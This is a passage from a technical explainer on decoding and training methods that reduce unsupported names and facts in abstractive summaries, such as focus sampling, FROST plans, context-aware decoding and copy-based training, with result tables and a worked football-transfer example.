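$$P(w) = \begin{cases} \text{softmax}(z_t + f_t)_w & \text{if } w \in V_k \cup F \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

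4. Run beam search with the permitted tokens. For another summary, draw a new set.

In the Walsall example, FAME gave "defender" a probability of 0.39, "Paddy" 0.28, "Leahy" 0.25 and "Falkirk" 0.08. If the draw misses "Paddy", a beam search of width 2 keeps "defender" and "Leahy". If it misses "Leahy", the decoder cannot write the player's surname anywhere in the summary. The topic scores only weakly favor keeping "Leahy" over "Paddy". With softmax over the four scores, "defender" (score 0.5) would have a 0.29 chance of being drawn first, "Leahy" and "Falkirk" (0.4 each) 0.26 each, and "Paddy" (0.1) 0.19.

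Aralikatte and colleagues compared focus sampling with two common forms of random sampling, which choose a new set of candidates at every step. Top-k sampling picks the next token at random from the most probable ones, here 640. Nucleus sampling picks from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a given total, here 0.95. For focus sampling they used $k$ = 10,000, a fifth of the vocabulary. They generated ten summaries of each XSum article with each method. These are the results for PEGFAME:

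| | Distinct summaries out of 10 | ROUGE-1 | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus sampling | 2.77 | 37.5 | 33.6 |
| Top-k sampling | 9.98 | 36.7 | 28.5 |
| Nucleus sampling | 9.99 | 34.2 | 23.2 |
| Focus vocabulary with top-k sampling | 8.99 | 31.5 | 22.8 |
| Focus vocabulary with nucleus sampling | 9.98 | 32.5 | 24.8 |

Focus sampling has the best entailment score, but its ten attempts give fewer than three different summaries on average. It is also the only method in the table that uses beam search, which favors probable sentences regardless of the vocabulary. The last two rows combine the restricted vocabulary with random sampling. The restriction lowers entailment from 28.5 to 22.8 in one row and raises it from 23.2 to 24.8 in the other. For PEGFAME, most of focus sampling's advantage in entailment therefore probably comes from beam search.

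The restriction itself helps ROBFAME more, raising entailment from 20.3 to 24.3 with top-k sampling and from 18.0 to 25.9 with nucleus sampling. This is presumably because ROBFAME's sharper topic distribution makes a random draw more likely to include the right words.

### When the right word is forbidden

PEGFAME's entailment score is 44.8 with ordinary beam search and the full vocabulary, so focus sampling lowers it by 11 points. To test the effect of vocabulary size, Aralikatte and colleagues also tried a version that always permits the $k$ tokens with the highest topic scores instead of drawing them at random.

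| Permitted topic tokens | PEGFAME: entailment | PEGFAME: ROUGE-1 | ROBFAME: entailment | ROBFAME: ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 44.8 | 45.31 | 41.3 | 42.15 |
| 10,000 | 40.2 | 42.76 | 40.7 | 41.58 |
| 1,000 | 33.6 | 37.40 | 37.3 | 39.58 |
| 200 | 27.0 | 31.05 | 32.4 | 35.99 |
| 50 | 20.8 | 24.30 | 27.1 | 30.90 |

Every reduction makes both models worse. For PEGFAME, drawing 10,000 tokens at random does about as much damage as keeping only the best 1,000.

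PEGFAME makes errors in summarizing the article about the forged Australian passports when it is restricted to fewer tokens. With the best 10,000, its summary is that Australia has expelled an Israeli diplomat over forged passports used in a killing in Dubai. With the best 1,000, the passports become "Australian visas used in the killing of a Palestinian", and the diplomat becomes "an Israeli diplomatic staff". With 500, the killing becomes an "Emirates terror attack". With 100, the summary begins "The Israeli government has been expelled from the country".

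The model and the article are the same each time, so the decoder evidently still gives "passports" a high score but can no longer output it. It outputs the best permitted substitute, and "visas" fits the sentence and the topic almost as well. The substitute then becomes context for the rest of the summary. Restricting the vocabulary blocks a word but doesn't change what made the decoder favor it, so the restriction can turn a supported statement into an unsupported one.

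Part of the fall in entailment at the smallest sizes must come from broken language. With 50 tokens, the same summary ends in the non-word "carjbest". Names are especially vulnerable because the decoder builds them from pieces, and one missing piece is enough to spoil a name. The Leahy article names the clubs Walsall and Falkirk, but in five focus-sampled summaries of it that Narayan and colleagues print, Walsall is always "Welsall", and Falkirk appears as "Falkiri" and "Falkock". Adding the source's own tokens to the permitted set would prevent such misspellings, but focus sampling adds only the frequent ones.

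### Deleting names from a plan

A narrower restriction covers only names, dates and numbers. FROST, the version of PEGASUS that lists its names before it writes the summary, allows this because a program can edit the list in between. For training, the developers put the names, dates and numbers of each reference summary in front of it, in order. The decoder thus learns to write a plan $c$ from the source $X$ and then a summary $s$ from both:

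$$p(c, s \mid X) = p(c \mid X)\; p(s \mid c, X)$$

Planning alone doesn't make a summary faithful, since FROST learns from the reference summaries which names to list. For the Leahy article, it generated the plan "Walsall, Falkirk, Liam Leahy, two" and a summary saying that Walsall had signed "Falkirk defender Liam Leahy on a two-year deal". The developers then delete anything in the plan that isn't in the source, including parts of names, and the decoder continues from the remaining plan. With the plan "Walsall, Falkirk, Leahy", the summary becomes "Walsall have signed Falkirk defender Leahy on a free transfer."

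This summary is entirely faithful, because the article says that Leahy joined on a free transfer. But that phrase did not come from the edited plan. With "two" removed, the decoder still ended the sentence with the terms of the deal, as transfer reports usually do, and this time the article supports those terms. When the developers trained the model on a different selection of articles, the same edited plan led to "for an undisclosed fee", which the article contradicts. Editing the plan cannot prevent this error, because the phrase contains no name or number.

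*Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* reports tests of deletion on two groups of XSum articles: about 3,500 whose reference summaries contain only names, dates and numbers found in the article, and about 7,800 whose reference summaries add new ones. The tests measure entity precision, which is the share of a summary's names, dates and numbers that occur in the article. Three people also rated summaries of 50 articles from each group for faithfulness, on a scale of 1 to 5.

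| | No new names in reference: precision | No new names: human rating | New names in reference: precision | New names: human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS | 0.800 | 4.20 | 0.361 | 3.15 |
| FROST | 0.751 | 4.13 | 0.357 | 3.31 |
| FROST with deletion | 0.943 | 4.09 | 0.746 | 3.53 |
| PEGASUS, filtered training | 0.887 | 4.39 | 0.501 | 3.37 |
| FROST, filtered training | 0.806 | 4.19 | 0.491 | 3.55 |
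| FROST, filtered training, with deletion | 0.943 | 4.41 | 0.826 | 3.85 |

For articles whose references add names, deletion raises FROST's entity precision from 0.357 to 0.746, but the human rating rises only from 3.31 to 3.53. For the other articles, precision rises from 0.751 to 0.943 and the rating falls from 4.13 to 4.09. Neither change in the ratings is significant.

Precision exaggerates the benefit because it measures exactly what the deletion removes. Like the measure used for SpanCopy, it doesn't assess what a summary says about its names. *A Grounded and Decomposed Framework for Relation-Level Hallucination Evaluation in Abstractive Summarization* (2026) points out this weakness in such measures. Precision also counts harmless entities as errors, such as a correct total that the article implies but doesn't state. That may partly explain why the rating doesn't improve on the easier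 articles, where FROST's summaries were already mostly faithful.

Even after names are deleted from the plan, a quarter of the entities in summaries of the harder articles do not appear in the source. Nothing forces the decoder to follow the plan, so it can put a deleted name back or add a new one.

Other researchers supply names instead of deleting them. *Using Multimodal and Language-Agnostic Sentence Embeddings for Abstractive Summarization* (2026) describes a French summarizer that extracts names from the source and gives them to the decoder as its first tokens. The source supports these names, but the decoder still has to generate the claims about them. *Constrained Abstractive Summarization* (2020) describes a method that guides generation with terms from the source. In the paper's examples, this guidance fixed some inconsistent summaries but introduced errors into others that had been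 consistent. The method generally worked better when people chose the terms.

### Filtering the training data

The results in the lower half of the table come from a simpler remedy. FROST's developers kept only the training pairs in which every name, date and number in the reference also occurs in the article, which left 62,700 of XSum's 204,000 pairs.

For plain PEGASUS, which has no plan to edit, filtering raised the human rating from 4.20 to 4.39 on the easier articles and from 3.15 to 3.37 on the harder ones. The 0.22-point gain on the harder articles matches the gain from deletion in FROST, and on the easier articles filtering did better than deletion. The gains from filtering are not significant either. Fifty articles per group are too few to show which remedy is better, but the ratings give no reason to prefer the more complicated one.

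The evidence is stronger for combining filtering and deletion. FROST with both scored 3.85 on the harder articles, significantly higher than PEGASUS or FROST with neither, but not significantly higher than FROST with only one of them. Raters also scored its summaries higher for overall quality, at 3.46 compared with 2.81 for FROST alone, even though ROUGE-1 on these articles fell from 49.02 to 42.93. Much of that drop is expected, because the references contain names that the model no longer adds.

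Filtering does not stop a model from inventing names. After filtered training, PEGASUS generated the name "Declan Leahy" for the footballer and FROST generated "Conor Leahy", although no reference in their training data contained an unsupported name. This is probably because the filter keeps reports in which the article gives the player's full name, so the model still learns to start a transfer summary with a first name and a surname, but sees few examples in which the article omits the first name. Wan and Bansal's corrector provides such examples by shortening the name in the reference and keeping the pair in the training data.

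Names in a summary can also come from pretraining or from other articles in the news data. Xiao and Carenini describe a PEGASUS summary that mentions "Ivan Watson", a CNN correspondent who does not appear in the article. They think the model learned the name from other reports about Yemen.

Both remedies also discourage correct additions, such as Juncker's first name.

### Composition sampling

Focus sampling produces varied summaries by changing the permitted words, while composition sampling, by Narayan and colleagues, does so by changing the plan. It uses nucleus sampling to write the plan, which is FROST's list of names, and then beam search to write the summary. The random choices affect only which names appear and in what order, so the summary stays fluent. Given a sampled plan with the names Walsall, Rory Leahy and Falkirk, ordinary nucleus sampling wrote a summary beginning "dawned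 on Walsall as they signed", while composition sampling wrote "Walsall have signed defender Rory Leahy from Falkirk."

The first name is still invented, and the other four samples used Liam, Wade, Todd and Greg. With name deletion, all five plans contained only "Leahy", and all five summaries were faithful.

The faithfulness ratings come from the same evaluation on 50 difficult XSum articles in which FAME scored 2.19 out of 4. People also rated diversity from 1 (two summaries of an article are identical) to 4 (they are clearly different).

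| | Faithfulness | Diversity | Distinct summaries out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus sampling with FAME | 1.88 | 1.84 | 2.6 |
| Nucleus sampling with PEGASUS | 2.00 | 3.11 | 5.0 |
| Nucleus sampling with FROST | 2.11 | 3.08 | 5.0 |
| Composition sampling | 2.37 | 2.73 | 4.7 |
| Composition sampling with deletion | 2.75 | 2.25 | 3.5 |

Deletion brings composition sampling's score close to the 2.78 that FROST got with deletion and ordinary beam search. It also makes the summaries more alike, because many of the differences between them were in invented names. On CNN/DailyMail, where the articles usually contain the names a summary needs, composition sampling with deletion scored 3.89 for faithfulness, compared with 3.08 for nucleus sampling.

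Focus sampling comes last in both ratings, though its faithfulness is not significantly below that of nucleus sampling with PEGASUS. The rated summaries must have been generated with randomly drawn vocabularies, because beam search would have produced one summary per article, rather than an average of 2.6, if the vocabulary had always consisted of the 10,000 highest-scoring tokens.

Narayan and colleagues list ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L scores of 42.76, 19.89 and 34.97 for focus sampling on the full XSum test set, which they describe as averages over five samples. These scores seem to come from a different method, because they are identical to those Aralikatte and colleagues reported for the fixed set of 10,000 tokens. With random draws, PEGFAME's ROUGE-1 was only 37.5. The choice of figure changes the comparison with nucleus sampling, which scored 38.49 with PEGASUS, about 4 points below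 the listed figure but 1 point above the one for random draws.

### Rejecting tokens during the search

A fixed list of permitted words cannot adapt to what the decoder has already written. In *Don't Say What You Don't Know*, King, Shen and colleagues (2022) instead check each candidate token as beam search reaches it. Their method, PINOCCHIO, can also go back a step or produce no summary.

They start by explaining why summarizers guess. In a sample of 43 XSum summaries about football signings, all gave the player's full name, 88% gave the position and 78% gave the length of the deal. Suppose the article doesn't mention the position and the model's best guess, "midfielder", has a probability of 0.35. Only 12% of such summaries leave the position out, so a model that maximizes likelihood writes "midfielder", although its own estimate gives that word a 65% chance of being wrong. BART wrote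 "midfielder Scott Graham on loan until the end of the season" for an article about Cheltenham Town signing Brian Graham, a striker, on a free transfer. The article didn't give his full name, his position or the length of the deal.

PINOCCHIO accepts a token if it passes at least one of eight checks, which are of three types:

- **Confidence:** the entropy of the next-token distribution is low.
- **Attention:** the source words that the decoder attends to resemble the token in spelling or meaning.
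- **Frequency:** the token is a very common word, such as "the", which is unlikely to be a hallucination.

In the Walsall example, "Paddy" would probably fail all the checks, because the entropy at that step is close to its maximum, the attention is on "Leahy" and "Falkirk", and "Paddy" is not a common word. "Leahy" and "Falkirk" would pass because of the attention they receive. The checks test only whether a token is connected to the source, so they wouldn't prevent "Walsall have signed Falkirk".

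If every leading candidate fails, the search deletes the last token of each partial summary, forbids those paths and tries again. After too many of these steps, it returns no summary. It also discards a finished summary if it backtracked repeatedly and the entropy stayed high.

| | BART | BART with PINOCCHIO |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries produced | 282 | 211 |
| Consistency with the article (1 to 5) | 3.908 | 4.19 |
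| Fully consistent | 28.7% | 42.2% |
| Fluency (1 to 5) | 4.794 | 4.649 |

The percentages overstate the gain because PINOCCHIO produced no summary for a quarter of the articles. The number of fully consistent summaries rose from about 81 to 89. BART's summaries of the skipped articles scored 0.44 points below its average, so its average on the remaining 211 must have been about 4.06. By that estimate, roughly half of the improvement in consistency comes from better wording and half from skipping difficult articles. Skipping them can still be the right choice if a wrong summary is worse than none.

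King and colleagues set the thresholds by hand from about 20 examples per dataset, and in preliminary tests the settings for BART did not work for PEGASUS. On CNN/DailyMail the checks rarely intervened.

Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixNLI*, replace the hand-made checks with a small language model trained to judge unfinished sentences. It estimates the probability $p_w$ that the source supports the summary so far, with candidate $w$ added. If $p_w$ is below 0.5, the decoder lowers the candidate's logit:

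$$z'_{t,w} = z_{t,w} + \lambda \log \frac{p_w}{1 - p_w}$$

If $p_w$ for "Paddy" is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 1, the word's logit falls from 2.0 to −0.2. With the other logits unchanged, its probability falls from 0.46 to 0.08. An unfinished sentence counts as supported if the article would support some sensible way of finishing it. "Walsall have signed Falkirk" should therefore avoid the penalty when the article mentions a left-back, because "defender Leahy" could follow. The penalty would apply if the sentence ended there.

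Harary and colleagues tested the method on 2,500 XSum articles with Llama models that had not been trained on XSum's references. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of summary sentences that the classifier MiniCheck labeled as supported rose from 81.5% to 87.0%, and the time per summary rose from 5.3 to 7.2 seconds. Ratings by GPT-4.1 also improved, but people did not rate the summaries.

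An earlier method, lookahead, completes the summary for every candidate token and scores the result. With the 1-billion-parameter model, lookahead reached 70.9%, compared with 74.8% for the new method, and took over 20 times as long. A completed summary can also contain an error unrelated to the candidate.

Detecting unsupported text from the first words of a sentence remains difficult. In the first third of a sentence, the small model's F1 score was only 27.0, though a version trained on complete sentences did worse, at 4.9. In a transfer report, the player's name often appears in that first third.

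### Replacing names afterwards

A name is easier to check once the whole sentence is written. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, let the summarizer finish and then look for names and quantities that don't occur in the source. They create alternative summaries by replacing each one with source entities of the same type, such as a person with another person. A classifier based on BART scores the original and the alternatives, and the method selects the summary with the highest score. To train the classifier, they used reference summaries whose names all occur in the article, along with false versions made by swapping in other names from the same article.

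The method changed 13.3% of BART's XSum summaries. Two annotators judged 95 of the changed ones before and after:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 23.8% | 59.5% |
| Extrinsic hallucination | 71.7% | 9.2% |
| Intrinsic hallucination | 1.7% | 29.1% |

Most of the extrinsic hallucinations disappear, but nearly half of those removed are replaced by intrinsic ones. Across all of BART's summaries, the share that is faithful would rise by about 5 points (13.3% of 35.7).

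Replacement works if the source contains the right answer. Changing "Paddy Leahy" to "Leahy", the obvious replacement, makes the summary faithful. Replacement fails if the source has no right answer, because the method can swap or keep a name but cannot delete it. BART wrote that Helmut Kohl had died at the age of 87, which is true but not in the article, and the correction changed his age to 39, a number that the article used for something else. In another case, a summarizer had correctly counted three fugitives in an article that never used the word "three", and the correction changed the number to two.

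## Source copying in large language models

Researchers designed copy modules and focus attention for networks with a separate encoder and decoder. Most large language models have only a decoder, which takes the instruction, the document and the summary so far as input in one continuous text and predicts the next token.

### Heads that learn to copy

A language model without an encoder has no separate cross-attention. Each token attends to all earlier ones through self-attention, and each head's attention weights sum to one over the prompt and the unfinished summary together. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 1,024 attention heads, and none is reserved for copying.

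Some attention heads learn to copy even without a built-in copy mechanism. Such a head attends to an earlier token and adds a vector to the decoder's state that raises that token's logit. Like focus attention, it changes logits, so the rest of the network can still outweigh its effect.

The best-known copying head is the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines it by its behavior on repeated random tokens. If token A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head attends to B and raises B's logit. This takes two heads in different layers. The first records in each token's vector which token came before it. The second, the induction head itself, attends to a token whose recorded predecessor matches the current token.

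In the Walsall example, the summary has reached "signed", which doesn't occur in the source, so exact matching finds nothing to copy. Olsson and colleagues argue that the same heads can also match tokens that are only similar. Exact matching would work one word later, once the summary contains "Leahy". An induction head would then favor "leaves", the word after it in the source, much as a pointer-generator tends to keep copying a sentence it has started.

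To find these heads, *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a sequence of $N$ = 1,000 common tokens, repeated once. The induction score is the average attention that a token in the second copy gives to the token that followed its first occurrence:

$$I = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} a_{N+k,\,k+1}$$

Here $a_{N+k,\,k+1}$ is the attention that the second copy of token $k$ gives to the first copy of token $k+1$. In the eight small models tested in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the top scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.98, while a random head would score about 0.01.

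A high score shows where a head attends, but not whether the model depends on that head. Researchers test this by switching heads off. In *Reading Without a Reader*, switching off only the top induction head clearly hurt copying in three of the models but had a weak or non-significant effect in the GPT-2 family. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that with all the induction heads switched off, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted patterned token sequences no better than chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model got much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads did little harm. Olsson and colleagues' evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

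### Copying the meaning without the wording

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second kind of induction head, which copies whole words or names instead of single tokens. To test a head, they ran the model on text where it was about to repeat a word made of several tokens, such as "waxwing", split into "w", "ax" and "wing". They then inserted the head's output from this run into a run with unrelated earlier text. If this raised the probability of "ax", two tokens ahead, the head was probably carrying the whole word.

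These concept heads and the token heads were largely separate. Switching off the token heads left Llama 2 unable to copy nonsense, but it could still translate words and give synonyms. Switching off the concept heads made it worse at translation and synonyms but not at exact copying. The results were similar for two other models and less clear for a fourth.

When Feucht and colleagues switched off 32 token heads in Llama 2 and asked it to copy a sentence, it paraphrased instead. It changed "in many cases" to "many times" and left out "not without pleasure". Unlike a pointer-generator's copy mechanism, concept heads can carry over the meaning of a source word without its exact form, as a faithful abstractive summary requires.

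### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for attention heads that fetch information from a long document. CopyNet partly inspired their work. They hid a sentence (the "needle") in unrelated text and asked the model a question that only this sentence answers. A head counts as copying a token if the model writes that token while the head gives its largest weight to the same token in the needle. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies.

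In every model tested, only about 3% to 6% of the attention heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head. Further training to handle longer texts or to chat hardly changed which heads these were.

One needle was the statement that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. With the strongest retrieval heads switched off, the model recovered only part of this, such as the sandwich without the park. With all of them off, it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge, a fluent and plausible answer that had nothing to do with the document. Switching off other heads at random had much less effect.

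Wu and colleagues also observed that retrieval heads can be active and still retrieve the wrong passage, even in models with no heads switched off. This fits the earlier finding that attention alone is a poor indicator of whether a summary is faithful.

### Training against a damaged copy of the model

Switching off retrieval heads is also an easy way to produce realistic errors for training. *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) switches off the top 100 heads to generate unfaithful answers to questions about documents. It then trains the full model on faithful and unfaithful answers, each with a marker indicating which kind to write. To generate an answer, its method, RHIO, computes logits with both markers and subtracts a fraction of the "unfaithful" logits.

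According to the classifier MiniCheck, the documents supported 82.4% of the statements from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained this way, compared with 73.0% after ordinary training on good answers. GPT-4o scored 82.3%. But on one of the five datasets, the answers included 42.1% of the expected claims, down from 47.9%, so some of the gain may come from leaving claims out.

Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, used a similar contrast with direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that works on pairs of outputs. Given a preferred output $y^+$ and a rejected output $y^-$ for the same input $x$, it minimizes

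$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p(y^- \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

where $p$ is the model in training, $p_0$ is the model before training and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss reacts to changes. Suppose the preferred summary is "Walsall have signed Leahy" and the rejected one is "Walsall have signed Paddy Leahy". At the start, the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the first and halves that of the second, the loss falls to 0.41 with $\beta = 0.5$. Unlike ordinary likelihood training, DPO directly penalizes the unsupported name.

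Ma and Okazaki trained a model to prefer its normal answers to those it gave with its retrieval heads switched off. On texts of 128,000 tokens, this raised the summarization score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from 27.8 to 33.5. Training with rejected answers produced by switching off the same number of other heads raised it to 34.6. The choice of heads therefore seems not to have mattered for summarization, though retrieval heads did matter more for tasks such as answering with citations.

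### Context-aware decoding

Another approach leaves the model as it is and compares its predictions with and without the source. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, call it context-aware decoding. At each step, the model computes its logits twice, once with the document in the prompt ($z_t$) and once without it ($z^0_t$), and combines them:

$$P(w) = \text{softmax}\big((1+a)\,z_t - a\,z^0_t\big)_w$$

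The number $a$ sets the strength of the adjustment. The method is equivalent to multiplying each token's probability by a power of how much more likely the source makes it:

$$P(w) \propto p(w \mid \text{source})\left(\frac{p(w \mid \text{source})}{p(w \mid \text{no source})}\right)^{a}$$

Van der Poel and colleagues' method also subtracts the predictions of a language model that isn't given the source, but only at steps where the summarizer's prediction is uncertain. The table shows the Walsall example with $a = 0.5$ and invented logits for the predictions made without the source.

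| Next token | Logit with source | Logit without source | Combined logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leahy | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Paddy | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| defender | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Falkirk | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

"Leahy" ranks first because the model would have given it very little probability without the source. The margin is small, and "Paddy" would still lead if $a$ were below about 0.45. "Falkirk" also gains, since the method raises the score of any word that the source makes more likely, even one that doesn't belong at this point in the sentence.

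The method fails if the source itself prompts the bad guess. "Leahy" is an Irish surname, so reading it could make "Paddy" more likely. If the source-free logit of "Paddy" were 0.5 instead of 2.2, its probability would rise from 0.46 to 0.52.

Shi and colleagues tested eight models with $a = 0.5$. FactKB, a trained classifier, scored how well the articles supported the summaries:

| Model | CNN/DailyMail: ordinary | CNN/DailyMail: context-aware | XSum: ordinary | XSum: context-aware |
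|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 13B | 77.8 | 84.1 | 47.2 | 64.9 |
| OPT 30B | 81.7 | 87.0 | 38.2 | 45.6 |
| GPT-Neo 3B | 80.5 | 87.5 | 54.0 | 65.1 |
| GPT-Neo 20B | 68.3 | 77.5 | 42.2 | 63.3 |
| LLaMA 13B | 80.2 | 90.8 | 53.5 | 73.4 |
| LLaMA 30B | 76.8 | 87.8 | 47.7 | 66.4 |
| FLAN-T5 3B | 90.2 | 93.9 | 31.9 | 35.9 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 90.4 | 93.1 | 29.8 | 35.0 |

ROUGE-L also rose in every case. One XSum article reports the death of the Irish actor Lally without giving his first name. With ordinary decoding, the summary called him "Pat Lally" and gave his age as 82, which is not in the article. With context-aware decoding, the summary called him "Actor Lally" and left out the age.

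These gains are much larger than those from focus attention, but the baseline was weak. Both versions drew words at random by nucleus sampling, which tends to produce less faithful summaries than beam search. A model is usually less certain without the article, and subtracting its flatter logits sharpens the combined distribution. If all the source-free logits in the Walsall example were equal, the method would still raise the probability of "Paddy" from 0.46 to 0.56. Some of the improvement may therefore come from less random word choice, which Shi and colleagues could have checked by also testing beam search. They also had no human ratings. The gains were smallest for FLAN-T5, the only models in the test trained to follow instructions, so current assistants would probably benefit less than the LLaMA models did.

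A fixed $a$ can also lower accuracy when the source and the model's memory already agree. On ordinary questions with a supporting document, the accuracy of the larger FLAN-T5 fell from 85.5% to 82.5% with $a = 1$. Later versions therefore adjust $a$ at each step. AdaCAD, for example, sets it to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, a measure of difference that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the Walsall example, $a$ would be only 0.06, and "Paddy" would stay well ahead. AdaCAD is meant for conflicts between the source and the model's memory, but the article about Leahy gives no first name, so it doesn't contradict "Paddy". *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) and *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) continue this line of work, and the first aims to prevent losses in cases where the adjustment isn't needed.

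### Teaching a model to quote

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, return to the idea behind the pointer-generator, that copied text is less likely to be wrong. They train the model to copy, without changing its decoder. Their two measures of copying are coverage $\kappa$ and density $\delta$:

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{f} |f|, \qquad \delta = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{f} |f|^2$$

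$|A|$ is the length of the answer, and $|f|$ is the length of each fragment copied from the source. If the source is "Leahy leaves Falkirk for Walsall", the answer "Walsall have signed Leahy" contains two copied fragments of one word each, so its coverage and density are both 0.5. An answer that repeats the whole source has a coverage of 1 and a density of 5.

Long and colleagues first compared six models' answers to 839 questions about supplied texts. Annotators had marked every unsupported word in the answers. The models that copied more had fewer unsupported words, but with only six models, which differ in many other ways, this doesn't show that copying caused the difference.

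In the first stage of their method, a model writes high-copying answers from three kinds of prompt. With CP-Order, it selects relevant sentences and puts them in order. With CP-Link, it also adds short transitions between them. With CP-Refine, one model writes an answer and another criticizes it until the answer copies enough. In the second stage, the researchers combine these answers with three ordinary ones, discard the poor ones and rank the rest. They then train the model with DPO to prefer the best copying answer. The method needed only 365 questions.

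The main test, FaithEval, uses texts with altered facts, and the correct answer is whatever the text states. The trained Llama 3 model got 92.8% right, compared with 80.2% for the best competing method. But 241 of the training questions came from a part of FaithEval not used for testing. On the three parts of another benchmark, ConFiQA, the model had a smaller lead of 5 to 9 points over the best method that had not trained on that benchmark. The training also attaches the correct answer to the preferred response, so the model may be learning more than how to copy.

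The same comparison includes CoCoLex, which encourages copying during decoding. With Llama 3, it scored 69.2% on FaithEval, while a prompt asking the model to rely on the text scored 67.1%. On ConFiQA, CoCoLex was slightly better than the prompt on one part and slightly worse on the other two. In this comparison, training the model to rely on the text helped far more than changing the decoder. However, the texts always contained an answer, unlike an XSum article that omits a person's first name.

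### What copying costs

Long and colleagues estimate readability by perplexity, where lower is better. These are averages over three question-answering datasets, with faithfulness scored by two automatic metrics:

| Prompt | Mistral 7B: faithfulness | Mistral 7B: perplexity | DeepSeek-V3: faithfulness | DeepSeek-V3: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on the text | 77.6 | 26.8 | 71.9 | 42.6 |
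| Give citations | 60.5 | 18.8 | 74.6 | 31.3 |
| CP-Order | 87.7 | 47.3 | 91.0 | 40.3 |
| CP-Link | 89.3 | 52.8 | 80.5 | 32.8 |
| CP-Refine | 87.3 | 21.0 | 88.9 | 26.1 |

Stringing sentences together makes the text's perplexity under Mistral much higher, and adding transitions doesn't help. CP-Refine avoids most of this increase and loses little faithfulness, because it lets the model reword the text where sentences meet. But perplexity is only a rough measure of how well a text reads, and faithfulness scores can be higher simply because text is copied.

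The loss of compression is harder to avoid. A copied sentence keeps all its details, so a summary made of whole sentences can be shortened only by dropping sentences. Truncating sentences saves space but can change their meaning, as in the pointer-generator's summary about Anthony Foley. A one-sentence XSum summary usually has to combine facts from several source sentences, which requires rewording.

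A model can also score well for faithfulness by writing short summaries that are less useful. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) found in *TrueBrief* that shorter summaries tended to score higher for faithfulness, so they averaged the faithfulness score with a completeness score.

### Training on unfaithful summaries

TrueBrief itself leaves the decoder alone and doesn't ask the model to copy. It takes a good summary, replaces some of its names with false ones, rewrites some sentences to include unsupported information, and uses DPO to train the model to prefer the original. GPT-4o then judged what share of the statements in each summary the source supported:

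| Size of Qwen2.5 model | Before training | Ordinary training | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The advantage over ordinary training disappears at 3 billion parameters, and using a larger model helps far more than either kind of training. The type of error also matters. The smallest model scored 0.77 when the rejected summaries contained false names and a little unsupported text, but only 0.71 when they contained false names alone. Heavier rewriting also worked less well. Lakara and colleagues suspect that obvious changes teach the model to recognize a style instead of an error.

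Invented errors may differ from the ones models really make. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, therefore had four language models summarize news articles and chats, and GPT-4o marked the unsupported words. They compared three ways of training on these marks:

- **Gradient ascent** reverses the usual loss for marked words, so that training lowers their probability.
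- **Unlikelihood training** minimizes $-\log(1-p)$ for each marked word, where $p$ is its probability.
- **Task vector negation** trains one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones, then adds the first change in weights to the original model and subtracts the second.

Gradient ascent worked only with a very small weight on the marked words. Larger weights left the model unable to write coherent text, probably because gradient ascent keeps lowering a word's logit even after the word has become unlikely. The gradient on the logit has size $1-p$ in gradient ascent and $p$ in unlikelihood training, where $p$ is the word's probability. For "Paddy", with a probability of 0.46, the two sizes are similar, at 0.54 and 0.46. Once the probability has fallen to 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.01.

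On XSum, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model had an AlignScore of 0.935 with task vector negation, up from 0.906 when trained only on faithful summaries. Other scores came from GPT-4o, which had also annotated the training data, and people did not rate the summaries. The gains are modest, but the trained model needs no second pass or extra checks when generating summaries.

### How faithful are current models?

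The software company Vectara runs a leaderboard on which models summarize more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, from news to technical manuals. Vectara prompts them to use only the information in the passage. Its own detection model scores each summary, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries it flags.

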